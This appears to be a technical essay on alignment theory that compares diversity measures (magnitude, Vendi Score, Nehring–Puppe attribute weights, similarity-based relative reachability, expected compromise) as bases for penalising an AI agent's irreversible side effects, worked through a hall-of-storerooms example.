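Some effective numbers behave differently. Many were designed for collections in which some kinds are more common than others, such as the animals in a forest. In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) study a family of measures that Leinster and Cobbold proposed. These measures depend on both how common each species is and how similar the species are.

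Let pᵢ be the proportion of the collection that belongs to species i. The average similarity of species i to the whole collection is then

(Zp)ᵢ = Σ over j of sᵢⱼ · pⱼ

A species is distinctive if this average is low. The family has a parameter q, its order, which controls how much rare species matter. At order 1, the diversity is

D₁ = exp(−Σ over i of pᵢ · ln (Zp)ᵢ)

An option set has no natural proportions, so a designer might give every option the same one. Each of the 102 end states then has p = 1/102, and the storerooms, which make up 98% of the collection, dominate the result.

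The Vendi Score has the same problem. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in 2023, and researchers now use it widely in machine learning. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) gives the score as exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of items. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and show how the collection's variety is divided among independent directions. If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If all n items are completely different, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

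| Effective number | Whole set | After X | After Y | After Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude | 3.01 | 2.01 | 3.01 | 2.00 |
| Leinster–Cobbold, order 1, equal proportions | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.77 | 2.00 |
| Vendi Score | 1.23 | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.00 |

Under the last two measures, locking storerooms increases diversity, and locking all of them increases it most. A penalty on losses would be 0.06 for locking the workshop and zero for Y or Z. If the penalty also counted gains, it would be about ten times as large for Y as for X.

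Adding copies lowers the score just as much. The workshop, the library and one storeroom have a Vendi Score of 3.00. Adding the other 99 storerooms reduces it to 1.23, although nobody has lost an option. At order 0, which gives rare options the most weight, the Leinster–Cobbold measure nearly avoids the problem, but its score still rises from 3.001 for the whole set to 3.008 after Y, when the agent locks rooms.

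Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Bervoets and Gravel describe a "relativist" view of biodiversity, in which a forest becomes less diverse if one species crowds out another, even though both survive. The same view makes sense for a dataset, since a question that is repeated many times in a test dominates the result. *Video-Index* (2026) uses the Vendi Score to estimate the number of distinct questions in tests of video understanding, and finds that a sample of 200 items typically counts as only 32. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the order-2 version of the score counts 73 websites as 12.0 distinct designs. The study does not use resampling with replacement, a standard way to estimate the margin of error, because the repeated items would bias the score downwards.

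*VendiRL* (2025) uses the score in reinforcement learning to measure how varied an agent's skills are. This is reasonable for a fixed number of skills, since a duplicate takes the place of a different skill. An option set is different because its size changes and the agent or person will choose only one of the options. Someone in the hall won't spend 98% of the time in storerooms because most of the doors lead to them. Giving the options equal proportions assumes something close to this, so the number of similar options affects the score again.

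Mironov and Prokhorenkova found other faults that appear even when the number of items stays the same. They proposed three axioms:

- **Monotonicity.** Increasing any of the distances increases diversity.
- **Uniqueness.** Replacing a distinct item with a copy of another reduces diversity.
- **Continuity.** Diversity varies continuously with the distances, without sudden jumps.

None of the 14 existing measures in their comparison satisfied all three. The Leinster–Cobbold measures with equal proportions fail uniqueness, and the Vendi Score fails both uniqueness and monotonicity. In one example with three points on a circle, moving an end point farther from the other two lowers the Vendi Score from 1.941 to 1.916.

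#### Choosing the proportions

Proportions do no harm if the designer chooses them to make diversity as high as possible. Leinster and Meckes study this maximum, and the best proportions turn out to be the same for every order q. It is therefore enough to use order 2, where diversity is 1 divided by the expected similarity of two options drawn at random:

D_max = max over p of 1 / (Σ over i and j of pᵢ · pⱼ · sᵢⱼ)

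Adding an option can't reduce this maximum, because the designer can always give the new option a proportion of zero. In the hall, the maximum is 3.0097, the same as the magnitude. The designer reaches it by giving about a third to the workshop, a third to the library, and a third to the storerooms combined.

The two agree whenever none of the weights that define magnitude is negative. When some are negative, adding an option that resembles the others can raise magnitude too much. Suppose ten villages lie on separate roads from a central town. Each village has a similarity of 0.4 to the town, and any two villages have a similarity of 0.16, since the road between them is twice as long. The villages have a magnitude of 4.10, and adding the town raises it to 5.29. That increase of 1.19 is more than a completely new option should add, even though the town partly resembles all ten villages. With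 only three villages, the town adds 0.01, so it adds more here when there are more alternatives to it. Nehring and Puppe found the same fault in Weitzman's recursion.

Maximum diversity avoids the mistake here. With ten villages, the town gets a proportion of zero and adds nothing to the diversity. That might not suit someone who particularly wanted to be in the town, but at least the penalty would not value the town above a place unlike any other.

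#### A measure based on overlapping space

A recent measure guarantees that an option never adds more to a larger set. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, represent each option as a point in ordinary Euclidean space and put a bump with a volume of 1 over it. The diversity of the set is the volume that the bumps cover together, counting any overlap once. For two points a distance r apart, their recommended shape of bump gives

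1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²)

where σ sets the width of the bumps. Exact duplicates add nothing, and m distinct points score somewhere between 1 and m. With σ = 1, a hundred storerooms spaced evenly along a stretch of 0.01 count as only 1.005 options. The idea resembles the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's "expected compromise", which depends on how close the available options come to each thing a person might want.

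Ban and colleagues prove that their measure satisfies all three of Mironov and Prokhorenkova's axioms for points in Euclidean space. Mironov and Prokhorenkova had found two measures that satisfy the axioms for any distances, but both are NP-hard to compute, so no known method computes them quickly for large sets. Fast methods can compute the new measure exactly in up to three dimensions. In more dimensions, random sampling can estimate it to any chosen accuracy in time proportional to the number of options times the number of dimensions. The measure could suit an agent whose learned representation already gives each state coordinates.

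#### The scale still matters

All these effective numbers depend on the units of distance. In the hall, multiplying every distance in the exponent by 100 reduces the similarity of two storerooms from 0.990 to 0.37. The hundred storerooms then count as 2.67 options, and the penalty for Y is 0.35 instead of 0.0009. Multiplying by 1,000 makes the whole set count as 101.55 options, close to the counting rule's result. Dividing every distance by a large enough number makes the whole hall count as little more than one option.

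A designer can try several scales and see whether the ranking of actions changes. Ban and colleagues describe work by Limbeck and others that combines magnitudes over many scales into one number. This avoids relying on a single scale, but the designer still needs to choose the range carefully, since at small enough scales every storeroom counts separately.

### What van Hees's results rule out

Van Hees's revised independence axiom is not the only route to a contradiction. He also considered these conditions:

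- **Transitivity**, which Pattanaik and Xu also assumed.
- **Distance decides.** If either of two options could join a set, the one farther from the set adds more freedom. Options at equal distances add the same amount.
- **Small differences have small effects.** There is a small threshold and a larger one. An option within the small threshold of some member of the set never adds more than an option that is at least the larger threshold away from every member.

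Suppose first that the distance to a set means the distance to its nearest member. Transitivity and the second condition are then enough for a contradiction. Take the holidays of one, two, three and four weeks again:

1. Two and three weeks are both one week from the nearest member of {1, 4}, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {1, 3, 4}.
2. One week is farther from {3, 4} than two weeks is, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
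3. By transitivity, {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
4. But one and three weeks are both one week from the nearest member of {2, 4}, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {2, 3, 4}.

The last two lines can't both be true. This argument doesn't assume that single options tie, so dropping indifference would not help. The contradiction arises because the distance to the nearest option doesn't reflect the rest of the set. A three-week holiday fills the gap between two and four weeks, while a one-week holiday extends the range, yet each is one week from its nearest neighbour.

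Summing an option's distances to all members takes the whole set into account. Ranking sets by the total of all their pairwise distances then satisfies transitivity and the second condition, but it conflicts with the third. Suppose the set contains 0 and 10 on a line. The point 5 adds 10 to the total, but the point −0.1 adds 10.2, even though it is almost a copy of 0. Averaging instead of summing leads to the same conflict. Van Hees also tried adding the nearest distance to the sum, but this fails too once there are enough options.

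In the hall, the total is 250 for the whole set, 149 after X and 21 after Y. The total includes the large distances from each storeroom to the workshop and the library, so with a hundred storerooms it counts these distances a hundred times.

A designer has to drop one of the conditions, and it should be the second. Transitivity has to stay because a penalty gives each outcome a number, and the ordering of numbers is always transitive. Dropping the third condition would allow a near-duplicate to count for more than something new. How much an option adds should depend on its similarity to every member of the set and on how similar those members are to one another, which no single distance to the set can capture.

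Neither Weitzman's measure nor magnitude satisfies this condition. Adding the one-week option to {2, 4} raises Weitzman's value from 2 to 4 and magnitude from 1.76 to 2.22. Adding the three-week option instead raises them only to 3 and 1.92. Van Hees pointed to Weitzman's measure as a possible solution, along with the work of Nehring and Puppe, who value options by their features.

His third condition is still too weak for a side-effect penalty, because it limits how much value one near-duplicate can add but not how much a hundred can add together. Weitzman's measure meets this condition in the hall and still gives Y a penalty of 0.90. A designer needs a limit on the combined value of any number of near-duplicates. Magnitude provides one for the storerooms, limiting their combined value to 1.0101.

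## Measuring a set of options by the features found in it

Two storerooms are close together because they share nearly all their features, so the distance between them summarizes what they have in common. In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) instead work directly from the features, defining the diversity of a set as the total weight of the features that at least one member has. Each feature counts once, however many members have it, so a hundred such storerooms can have little more diversity than one.

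### Whales, rhinoceroses and sharks

Let X be the finite set of all options. An attribute is the set of all options that have a given feature. For example, if whales and rhinoceroses are the only mammals in X, the attribute "being a mammal" is the set {whale, rhinoceros}. Two features that belong to exactly the same options form a single attribute, whose weight is the sum of their weights.

Each attribute A has a weight λ_A, which is zero or more. The diversity of a set S is then

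v(S) = Σ of λ_A over all attributes A that contain at least one member of S

Nehring and Puppe illustrate this with whales, rhinoceroses and sharks. Suppose that being a mammal has weight 1, and that the features found only in whales have a total weight of 1, as do those found only in rhinoceroses. Suppose also that the features found only in sharks, including being a fish, have a total weight of 2.

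| Set | v |
| --- | --- |
| Any one species | 2 |
| Whale and shark | 4 |
| Whale and rhinoceros | 3 |
| All three | 5 |

The whale and the shark share no features, so the value of the pair is the sum of their separate values. The whale and the rhinoceros together are worth 1 less than the sum of their values, because the feature "being a mammal" counts only once.

### How much one more option adds

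A new option adds to a set the weight of those of its attributes that no existing member has. The rhinoceros adds 2 to a set containing only the shark, but 1 to a set containing the shark and the whale. A set has every attribute that its subsets have, so an option never adds more to a set than to one of its subsets, a property called submodularity. Magnitude is not submodular, because the central town added 0.01 to the magnitude of three villages but 1.19 to that of ten. Therefore, no choice of non-negative weights could reproduce magnitude in general.

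The rule also breaks the independence axiom, as any acceptable measure must. Suppose being a train and being a car each have weight 1, and each car colour has weight 0.001. A red car adds 1.001 to a set containing only the train, but 0.001 to a set containing only the blue car.

Two familiar rules are special cases. Nehring and Puppe (2003), in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies*, point out that v is a simple sum over options if every attribute belongs to only one option. With equal weights, this sum is the counting rule. At the other extreme, if the attributes form a chain, so that one of any two attributes contains the other, the value of a set equals the value of its best member, which is the usual rule in economics.

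A designer can also work backwards from v to the weights. In the species example, removing the whale from the full list reduces v by 1, and so does removing only the rhinoceros. Removing both reduces v by 3. The extra 1 is the weight of being a mammal, which disappears only when both are gone. The general formula is

λ_A = Σ over all subsets S of A of (−1)^(|A| − |S| + 1) · v(X without S)

For A = {whale, rhinoceros}, this gives 4 + 4 − 5 − 2 = 1. The formula gives exactly one set of weights for any valuation v of sets that assigns 0 to the empty set, but some of the weights may be negative. They are all non-negative exactly when adding options never lowers v and v satisfies a stronger form of submodularity. The formula can therefore also be used to test whether a proposed measure fits the theory.

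The theory also covers uncertainty about which options will last. The expected gain from saving a species is the sum of its attributes' weights, each multiplied by the chance that no other species with that attribute survives. Nehring and Puppe compare saving one of the few rhinoceros species with saving an unrelated species that has many distant relatives. Saving the unrelated species adds more diversity in the short run, while other rhinoceroses are still alive. But all rhinoceros species are endangered, so the saved one may eventually be the last species with the features they share. Similarly, if two storerooms remain and each has an independent 10% chance of burning down, locking one raises the chance of ending up with no usable storeroom from 1% to 10%.

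### When distances are enough

A list of n options has 2ⁿ − 1 possible attributes but at most n(n − 1) distances between pairs, so distances are much easier to collect. In this theory, the distance from x to y is v({x, y}) − v({y}), the weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks. The distance is the same in both directions only if x and y are equally valuable on their own.

Distances provide all the information needed if the attributes form a hierarchy, meaning that whenever two attributes overlap, one contains the other. Weitzman's rule of adding the distance to the nearest existing option is then correct. The hall's attributes form a hierarchy, so we can calculate their weights from the distances. The weight of "being a storeroom" is the distance from a storeroom to another kind of room minus the distance between two storerooms, 0.99995 − 0.00995 = 0.99. Each storeroom also has its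 own weight of 0.00995, and ninety of these weights add up to the 0.90 penalty that Weitzman's measure gave Y.

Distances are also enough if the options can be arranged in a line so that each attribute covers an unbroken stretch. Suppose "living in the ocean" also has weight 1. The whale has both this attribute and "being a mammal", but neither attribute contains the other, so the species no longer form a hierarchy. In the order rhinoceros, whale, shark, however, each attribute covers an unbroken stretch. The value of the full set is therefore the value of the rhinoceros plus the distance from each later species to the one before it, 2 + 2 + 2 = 6.

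The general condition is that the attributes are acyclic, which rules out any ring of three or more options in which each neighbouring pair shares an attribute that no other option in the ring has. Subject to a technical condition, Nehring and Puppe prove that pairwise distances and the values of single options determine v, and that v never falls as distances increase, exactly when the attributes are acyclic. When they are acyclic, the distances combine into the length of a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that joins all the options.

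The distances between pairs of options do not determine the value of the whole set. Suppose the workshop and the library have desks, the library and the storeroom have shelves, and the workshop and the storeroom have sinks, with weight 1 per feature. Each room alone is worth 2, each pair is worth 3, and all three rooms together are also worth 3. Now suppose instead that each room has one feature of its own and all three have windows, again with weight 1 per feature. Each room is still worth 2 and each pair 3, so the distances are unchanged, but all three rooms together are worth 4. Locking one room therefore leaves the value of the available rooms unchanged in the first building and lowers it by 1 in the second.

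Nehring and Puppe acknowledge that lines and hierarchies are less natural models for opportunities than for some other applications. An agent's or a person's options usually differ in several unrelated ways, and a hierarchy requires ranking those differences by importance.

### Two sets with the same distances

The best example of this problem uses options with four yes-or-no features. Each option could be a state of a building, written as four digits that show whether the heating, water, lift and alarm are on (1) or off (0).

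| Set | Options | Feature settings found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S₁ | 0000, 0011, 1010, 0110 | 8 of 8 |
| S₂ | 0000, 0011, 1010, 1001 | 7 of 8 |

Any two options in the same set differ in exactly two features. If similarity is e to the power of minus the number of differences, both sets have a magnitude of 2.84. The other distance-based measures also give the two sets equal scores, because the distances are the same in both. But the water is off in every option in S₂, while S₁ includes both settings of every feature.

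Nehring and Puppe conclude that S₁ is unambiguously more diverse, assuming that attributes fixing the same number of features have the same positive weight. This holds even when combinations of features have their own weights. Each set contains 18 of the 24 possible settings of two features and 16 of the 32 possible settings of three, so S₁ is ahead by one attribute, "the water is on".

The order can reverse when the weights are unequal. Only S₂ has an option with both the heating and the alarm on, so someone who cares mainly about that combination will prefer S₂. This choice between water and the combination of heating and alarm is visible in the features but not in the distances.

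This matters for side effects because designers usually describe a state by many features, such as the position of a box, whether a door is locked and whether a vase is whole. A typical irreversible side effect fixes one of these features permanently. Suppose all 16 states of the building are reachable from the baseline. An agent that leaves only S₂ reachable has permanently cut off the water, and one that leaves only S₁ reachable has not, but a penalty on the loss of magnitude would be the same for both.

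### Treating features as goals

The attributes can also serve as goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* defines a goal as a set of states in which a person would consider the goal achieved. For example, "have a storeroom" is the set of all storerooms. An attribute A therefore corresponds to the goal "reach some state in A". The paper measures a person's ability to achieve a goal by the discounted probability of reaching any state in the set.

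This connects directly to the penalties, because the general form from Krakovna and colleagues adds up weighted losses over a list of sources of value. Those sources can be the attributes, with weights λ_A. The value of a state for attribute A is then the highest probability of ever reaching A from that state, and differences are truncated so that only losses count.

In a deterministic environment with undiscounted reachability, each of these values is 0 or 1. As before, B is the set of states reachable from the baseline and K is the set the agent has kept, those reachable from its current state. An attribute contributes its full weight if it has a member in B but none in K, and contributes nothing otherwise. Now v(K ∪ B) is the weight of all attributes found in K or B, and v(K) is the weight of those found in K. Subtracting leaves exactly the attributes that the agent has lost:

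d(current; baseline) = v(K ∪ B) − v(K)

The penalty equals the diversity that the baseline options would add to the options the agent still has. This follows from combining the formulas of Krakovna and colleagues with those of Nehring and Puppe, not from a theorem by either group.

Relative reachability is the special case in which each attribute contains a single state and has a weight of 1 divided by the number of states. It counts states because it includes only goals such as "reach c17", not goals such as "reach a storeroom".

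Goals that include many states also give more sensible results when outcomes are random. Suppose an action leads to c1 or c2 with equal probability, and these are the only storerooms the agent can reach. Each has a reachability of 1/2, so a goal restricted to c1 may fail, even though the agent is certain to reach a storeroom and the difference between the two hardly matters to anyone.

### Lost options and swapped options

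A simpler penalty would be the fall in total diversity, v(B) − v(K). It gives the same result in the hall, where the agent only locks doors and never creates new options, but it fails when an agent destroys one thing and supplies another.

Krakovna and colleagues describe this problem for empowerment, an older measure of how much an agent's actions can influence future states. Empowerment can stay the same if one reachable state replaces another. In their example, the agent replaces sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase. A penalty on lost empowerment could be zero even though the sushi is gone.

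The same happens with a total based on attributes. Suppose having the sushi and having the vase are separate attributes, each with weight 1, and nothing else changes.

| Penalty | Formula | Result of the swap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fall in total diversity | v(B) − v(K) | 0 |
| Losses only | v(K ∪ B) − v(K) | 1 |
| Losses and gains | 2v(K ∪ B) − v(B) − v(K) | 2 |

The penalty on losses alone applies to the swap, but it still lets one near-duplicate substitute for another. If the agent locks one storeroom and builds another just like it, the feature "being a storeroom" is still available, so the penalty covers only the loss of whatever was unique to the old room. Relative reachability would penalize the loss of the old room as a whole state.

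*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* describes a system meant to increase people's power rather than limit the agent's side effects. If a person can achieve k goals with certainty and no others at all, the paper's measure of individual power is log₂ k, which is the logarithm of v with a weight of 1 for each goal. One of the paper's axioms requires power to depend only on how achievable the goals are, not on which goals they are. Replacing one achievable goal with another therefore leaves power unchanged, so a penalty on lost power would also miss the sushi.

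Still, goals solve another problem with empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states. People want a clean room, for example, and don't care where each dust particle is. In the paper's example, an assistant can either let a person operate a board of seven useless switches or help the person achieve any of four goals. The interaction lasts three steps. At each step, the person can flip one switch or none, so the board allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant helps, the person can achieve one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the board, even though the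 person can't achieve any goal with it. With a weight of 1 on each goal, v is 0 for the board and 4 for the help.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. With two goals, an interface that delivers the chosen one 90% of the time scores 0.9 bits. If someone rewires the interface so that each choice produces the other outcome, the score stays the same, but the person never gets what they chose. Neither the number of outcomes a person can bring about nor how clearly those outcomes reveal the person's intentions shows whether they are the outcomes the person wants. A penalty that protects goals has to specify which states satisfy each goal.

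### The hall with a weight for each kind

In the hall, suppose the workshop, the library and "being a storeroom" each have a weight of 1, and each individual storeroom has an additional weight of 0.001. The baseline options are then worth 3.1 in total.

| Action | What the agent loses | Penalty with attributes | Relative reachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | the workshop | 1 | 0.0098 |
| Y | 90 individual storerooms | 0.09 | 0.882 |
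| Z | all 100 individual storerooms and "being a storeroom" | 1.1 | 0.980 |

The penalty is 0.001 for locking each of the first 99 storerooms and 1.001 for locking the last one, whichever room is left until last. Fixed weights on individual states could not produce this pattern.

The penalty weight β now works as intended. Suppose again that X gives the agent 1 unit of task reward. Any β above 1 stops the agent from taking X. With β only slightly above 1, the agent will still lock ninety storerooms for a gain of 0.1 units, whereas under relative reachability it needed about 90.

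The formula has to measure what the agent loses given what remains. Calculating the diversity of the locked rooms alone would give Y a penalty of 1.09, more than X's, because it would count the attribute "being a storeroom", which is found among the ninety locked rooms. The agent hasn't lost that attribute, since ten storerooms are still open.

Small weights can still add up to a large penalty. With 1,000 storerooms and the same weight of 0.001 for each, locking 990 would incur a penalty of 0.99, almost as much as locking the workshop. With 10,000 storerooms, locking all but ten would incur a penalty of 9.99. The designer can prevent this by fixing the total weight for individual storerooms at 0.1 and dividing it among however many the model contains.

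The duplication test shows how to do this in general. When the designer splits a state into n copies, every attribute that contained the state should contain all the copies, and the copies should receive no new weight of their own. Every penalty then stays the same. In the room with a vase and a drawer of confetti, suppose "vase whole", "vase broken", "drawer open" and "drawer sealed" each have a weight of 1. Breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 1, and so does sealing the drawer, whether the model includes one confetti arrangement or a million. The penalty passes the test because the designer has decided that the arrangements don't matter. If someone cares about a particular arrangement, the designer can give it a weight without weighting all the others.

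### Choosing which attributes to include

The 102 end states have 2¹⁰² − 1 possible attributes, about 5 × 10³⁰. The weights above use only 103 of these, one for each end state and one for "being a storeroom". Designers of larger models also need to exclude almost all possible attributes, preferably by a sensible rule.

Nehring and Puppe recommend keeping only attributes that follow a pattern. For a quantity such as weight, the pattern could be intervals, which would include "between 3 and 5 kilograms" but exclude "an odd number of grams". Where options have several features, a natural rule is to let each attribute restrict each feature separately. A building with four yes-or-no features has 16 states and 65,535 possible attributes, but only 81 of those attributes follow this rule. If the weight of each combination is also the product of separate weights for its features, 12 numbers determine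 all 81 weights. With 20 features, about 3.5 billion attributes follow the rule, and 60 numbers determine their weights.

This saves a lot of work but excludes some important goals. Suppose a building has two fire exits. "At least one exit works" is not in the simpler family, because it doesn't restrict either exit separately. With only "exit 1 works" and "exit 2 works", at equal weight, blocking the remaining exit is penalized no more than blocking the first. Adding a large weight for "at least one exit works" makes the penalty for losing the last exit much larger, as it should be. Nehring and Puppe regard an attribute such as "is a mammal or lives in the ocean" as artificial, which seems right for species. But people's goals often do contain an "or", because they need one of several things and don't mind which.

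A designer can also measure diversity without listing the attributes. *Query Answering under Volume-Based Diversity Functions* (2025) proves that any diversity function of this kind is equivalent to one that measures a volume. Each option covers a region, and the diversity of a set is the volume its members cover together, so an overlap between regions corresponds to a shared attribute. The measure from Ban and colleagues works this way, placing a bump over each option. Its weights are harder to inspect than those in a list of attributes, because they depend on where each option lies and how wide the bumps are.

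If the designer can list the attributes but not check them all, it may help to draw goals at random, in proportion to their weights, and check how many the agent has lost. With the weights in the hall, ten such draws would miss the workshop about 2% of the time, while ten end states drawn at random would miss it about 90% of the time.

### Deciding the weights

Setting the weights requires a judgement about what matters. One way to set them is to add up the judgements of everyone affected. *Diversity in Schumpeterian games* (2025) applies the theory to competing technologies and defines an attribute's weight as the total value that consumers assign to it. If the same rule were used for side effects, the penalty would equal the sum of the penalties that each person's own weights would produce.

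Adding weights also means the designer doesn't have to choose between the majority's view of which states are alike and the widow's view of the bath water in Armstrong's example. The feature "this particular water" gets whatever weight the widow gives it, and everyone else can still treat the water as interchangeable with tap water. The designer must still make the weights comparable between people, or someone could dominate the penalty by reporting very large numbers.

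Another approach is to treat the weights as probabilities of what people will want next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, where each task could be to reach any state with a given attribute. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* starts with equal weights but suggests the system could update them as it learns about people's goals. It also warns that a developer might choose a convenient but inaccurate set of goals. Equal weights don't prevent this, because listing a hundred separate storeroom goals and one workshop goal would bring back the counting problem. The same risk arises in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which aims to cover any condition a person might want to bring about.

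### What counts as a new preference

The choice of attributes can change the result even when everyone agrees on the options. *Preference diversity* (Ammann and Puppe, 2025) applies the theory to committees whose members each rank the same alternatives from best to worst. It proposes eight lists of attributes, which differ in what makes an additional ranking count as new. For five of these lists, the table shows the smallest number of rankings that together contain every attribute when there are three alternatives.

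| Model | What a new ranking has to add | Rankings needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condorcet | one alternative above another, where every existing ranking has the reverse | 2 |
| Plurality | a new top choice | 3 |
| Rising rank | an alternative in a higher position than in any existing ranking | 3 |
| Rank | an alternative in a position it has in no existing ranking | 3 |
| Cardinality | any difference | 6 |

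The other three models look at how far apart two alternatives are in a ranking, or at which alternatives fill the top few places.

Suppose the committee's rankings are abc, acb and cab, and a new member ranks the alternatives cba. The new member adds diversity under the Condorcet model, because everyone else prefers a to b, but not under the plurality model, because someone already puts c first. However, the Condorcet model treats any two opposite rankings as maximally diverse, however many alternatives there are. If the six rankings of three alternatives were end states, an agent could eliminate four of them without penalty as long as two opposite rankings remained. Under the cardinality model with equal weights, the agent would incur the same penalty for each ranking it eliminated, as under relative reachability.

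Not every plausible measure fits the theory. Ammann and Puppe consider counting the Pareto-optimal alternatives, those that no other alternative beats in every ranking. Adding the ranking acb to a set containing only abc leaves the number at one, but adding it to a set containing abc and bca raises the number from two to three. The same ranking adds more to the larger set, so the measure isn't submodular. The formula for recovering weights gives the attribute "this alternative is not last" a weight of −1, and a penalty with that weight would reward an agent for eliminating the attribute.

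Ammann and Puppe leave two matters for later work that affect how far their results can guide a penalty. They ignore how many people hold each ranking, which is reasonable for option sets because an exact copy shouldn't add anything. More importantly, they ask only whether a new ranking increases diversity, not by how much. By that test, the weights used in the hall are the same as counting, because both make every additional storeroom increase v. "Being a storeroom" is the union of the hundred individual storerooms, so including it changes only how much a room adds, not whether it adds something. The improvement over counting therefore depends entirely on the sizes of the weights, 1 for the kind and 0.001 for each room.

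## Putting similarity into relative reachability

A designer who wants to keep relative reachability can change two parts of its formula. One is the reachability of each state, which can give credit for reaching something similar. The other is the equal weight on every state. Changing both gives

d(current; baseline) = Σ over all states s of w_s · max(R_δ(baseline; s) − R_δ(current; s), 0)

where the weights w_s add up to 1 and R_δ is the new version of reachability. Krakovna and colleagues mention both changes, the first in an appendix and the second as an idea for later work, but they don't combine them. In the three-kinds example, either change alone leaves half of the fault in place. The two together remove nearly all of it, provided the designer picks a suitable distance scale.

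### Credit for reaching a similar state

Krakovna and colleagues had large state spaces in mind, where an agent may be unable to reach a given state exactly but able to get close to it. Let δ(x, s) be the distance between states x and s, so that e^(−δ(x, s)) is their similarity. The discounted version of similarity-based reachability is

R_δ(x; s) = max over policies π of Σ over t ≥ 0 of (1 − γ) · γᵗ · E[e^(−δ(xₜ, s))]

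Here xₜ is the state that the agent is in after following π for t steps from x. The agent in effect earns a reward at each step for being somewhere similar to s, and the factors (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the result stays between 0 and 1. The undiscounted version looks only at where the agent ends up:

R_δ(x; s) = max over policies π of the limit, as t grows, of E[e^(−δ(xₜ, s))]

In the hall, the agent stays in whichever end state it enters, so the undiscounted value for a target is its similarity to the closest end state that is still open. The distances are again 0.01 between two storerooms and 10 between any other two end states. With every door open, all 102 targets have a value of 1.

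- If X locks the workshop, the closest remaining room has a similarity of 0.00005 to it. The workshop loses almost its whole value, and the average loss over 102 targets is 0.0098.
- If Y locks 90 storerooms, another storeroom with a similarity of 0.990 is still open. Each locked room loses 0.00995, and the average loss is 0.0088.
- If Z locks all 100 storerooms, each of them loses almost its whole value, and the average loss is 0.980.

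Ordinary relative reachability made Y's penalty ninety times X's. Adding similarity makes Y's penalty slightly smaller than X's, which is a large improvement, but Z's penalty is still a hundred times X's. Discounting multiplies all three penalties by γ, as it did before.

Partial credit also helps when outcomes are random. If an action leads to c1 or c2 with equal probability, each has an ordinary reachability of 1/2 but a similarity-based reachability of 0.995. But this averaging also gives an agent that is certain to reach a state half similar to the target the same credit as one with an even chance of reaching the target itself, even if a half-similar state is useless.

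Similarity-based reachability is supposed to include ordinary reachability as a limiting case. If the distance is 0 between a state and itself and infinite between different states, only the exact target earns credit. If the agent arrives after N steps and stays, the sum is γᴺ, the ordinary value. Krakovna and colleagues state this equality for all states, but their proof assumes that the agent can stay at the target.

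Often the agent can't stay in a state it has reached. In the sushi gridworld, the belt moves after every action, so a state with the dish halfway along the belt lasts for one step. The sum for such a state is (1 − γ)γᴺ, which is a hundredth of the ordinary value when γ = 0.99, and the undiscounted value is 0. States that the agent can only pass through therefore contribute almost nothing to the penalty. A designer could instead score each run by its best moment, using the expected maximum of γᵗ · e^(−δ(xₜ, s)) over t. This returns ordinary reachability exactly, but the agent has to keep track of the best moment so far.

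### The expected compromise

Gustafsson's expected compromise comes from the literature on freedom of choice but is closely related. His proposal of 2010 imagines that someone wants an option drawn at random from everything possible and has to settle for the nearest option on offer. A set of options gives more freedom if this compromise is smaller on average. For an option set A, the expected compromise is

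C(A) = Σ over s of p(s) · (distance from s to the nearest member of A)

where p(s) is the probability of drawing s. If the distance is 1 minus the similarity, the compromise for a target in the hall is 1 minus its undiscounted similarity-based reachability. The penalties of 0.0098, 0.0088 and 0.980 are therefore also the amounts by which X, Y and Z raise the expected compromise, when each end state has the same probability. (The two match because the agent only loses options here. When it also gains some, the penalty adds up the targets that have become harder to approach and ignores the rest.)

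Van Hees showed that judging a new option by its distance to the nearest existing one leads to contradictions. Gustafsson's measure avoids them by using the distance from every possible target to the nearest available option. With holidays of one to four weeks, all equally likely to be wanted, the set {3, 4} has an expected compromise (the average of these distances) of 0.75. Adding either the one-week or the two-week holiday lowers it to 0.25. The measure therefore violates van Hees's condition that the more distant option must add more, which was the right condition to drop.

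But the expected compromise depends heavily on p. With equal probabilities for all end states, 98% of the draws are storerooms, so an agent that locks them all puts the drawn end state out of reach nearly every time. If the workshop, the library and some storeroom are each drawn a third of the time, the penalties become 0.333 for X, 0.003 for Y and 0.333 for Z.

Splitting one storeroom into n exact copies shows this dependence. With three end states, one of each kind, X and Z each raise the expected compromise by 1/3. With n copies of the storeroom, X raises it by 1/(n + 2) and Z by n/(n + 2). Locking only some of the copies correctly leaves the expected compromise unchanged, but under a uniform distribution over states, each added copy makes the imaginary person more likely to want a storeroom. The expected compromise from X or Z therefore still depends on how many states of each kind there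 are.

### Weights from human feedback

The weights w_s in the penalty have the same role as Gustafsson's probabilities. A designer could learn these weights from human feedback, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest.

In the usual method, people compare two alternatives at a time, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-duplicate alternatives can considerably change the standard algorithm's result, even with unlimited data. The algorithm ranks alternatives by their average win rate against all the others, so a hundred copies of one alternative count as a hundred opponents.

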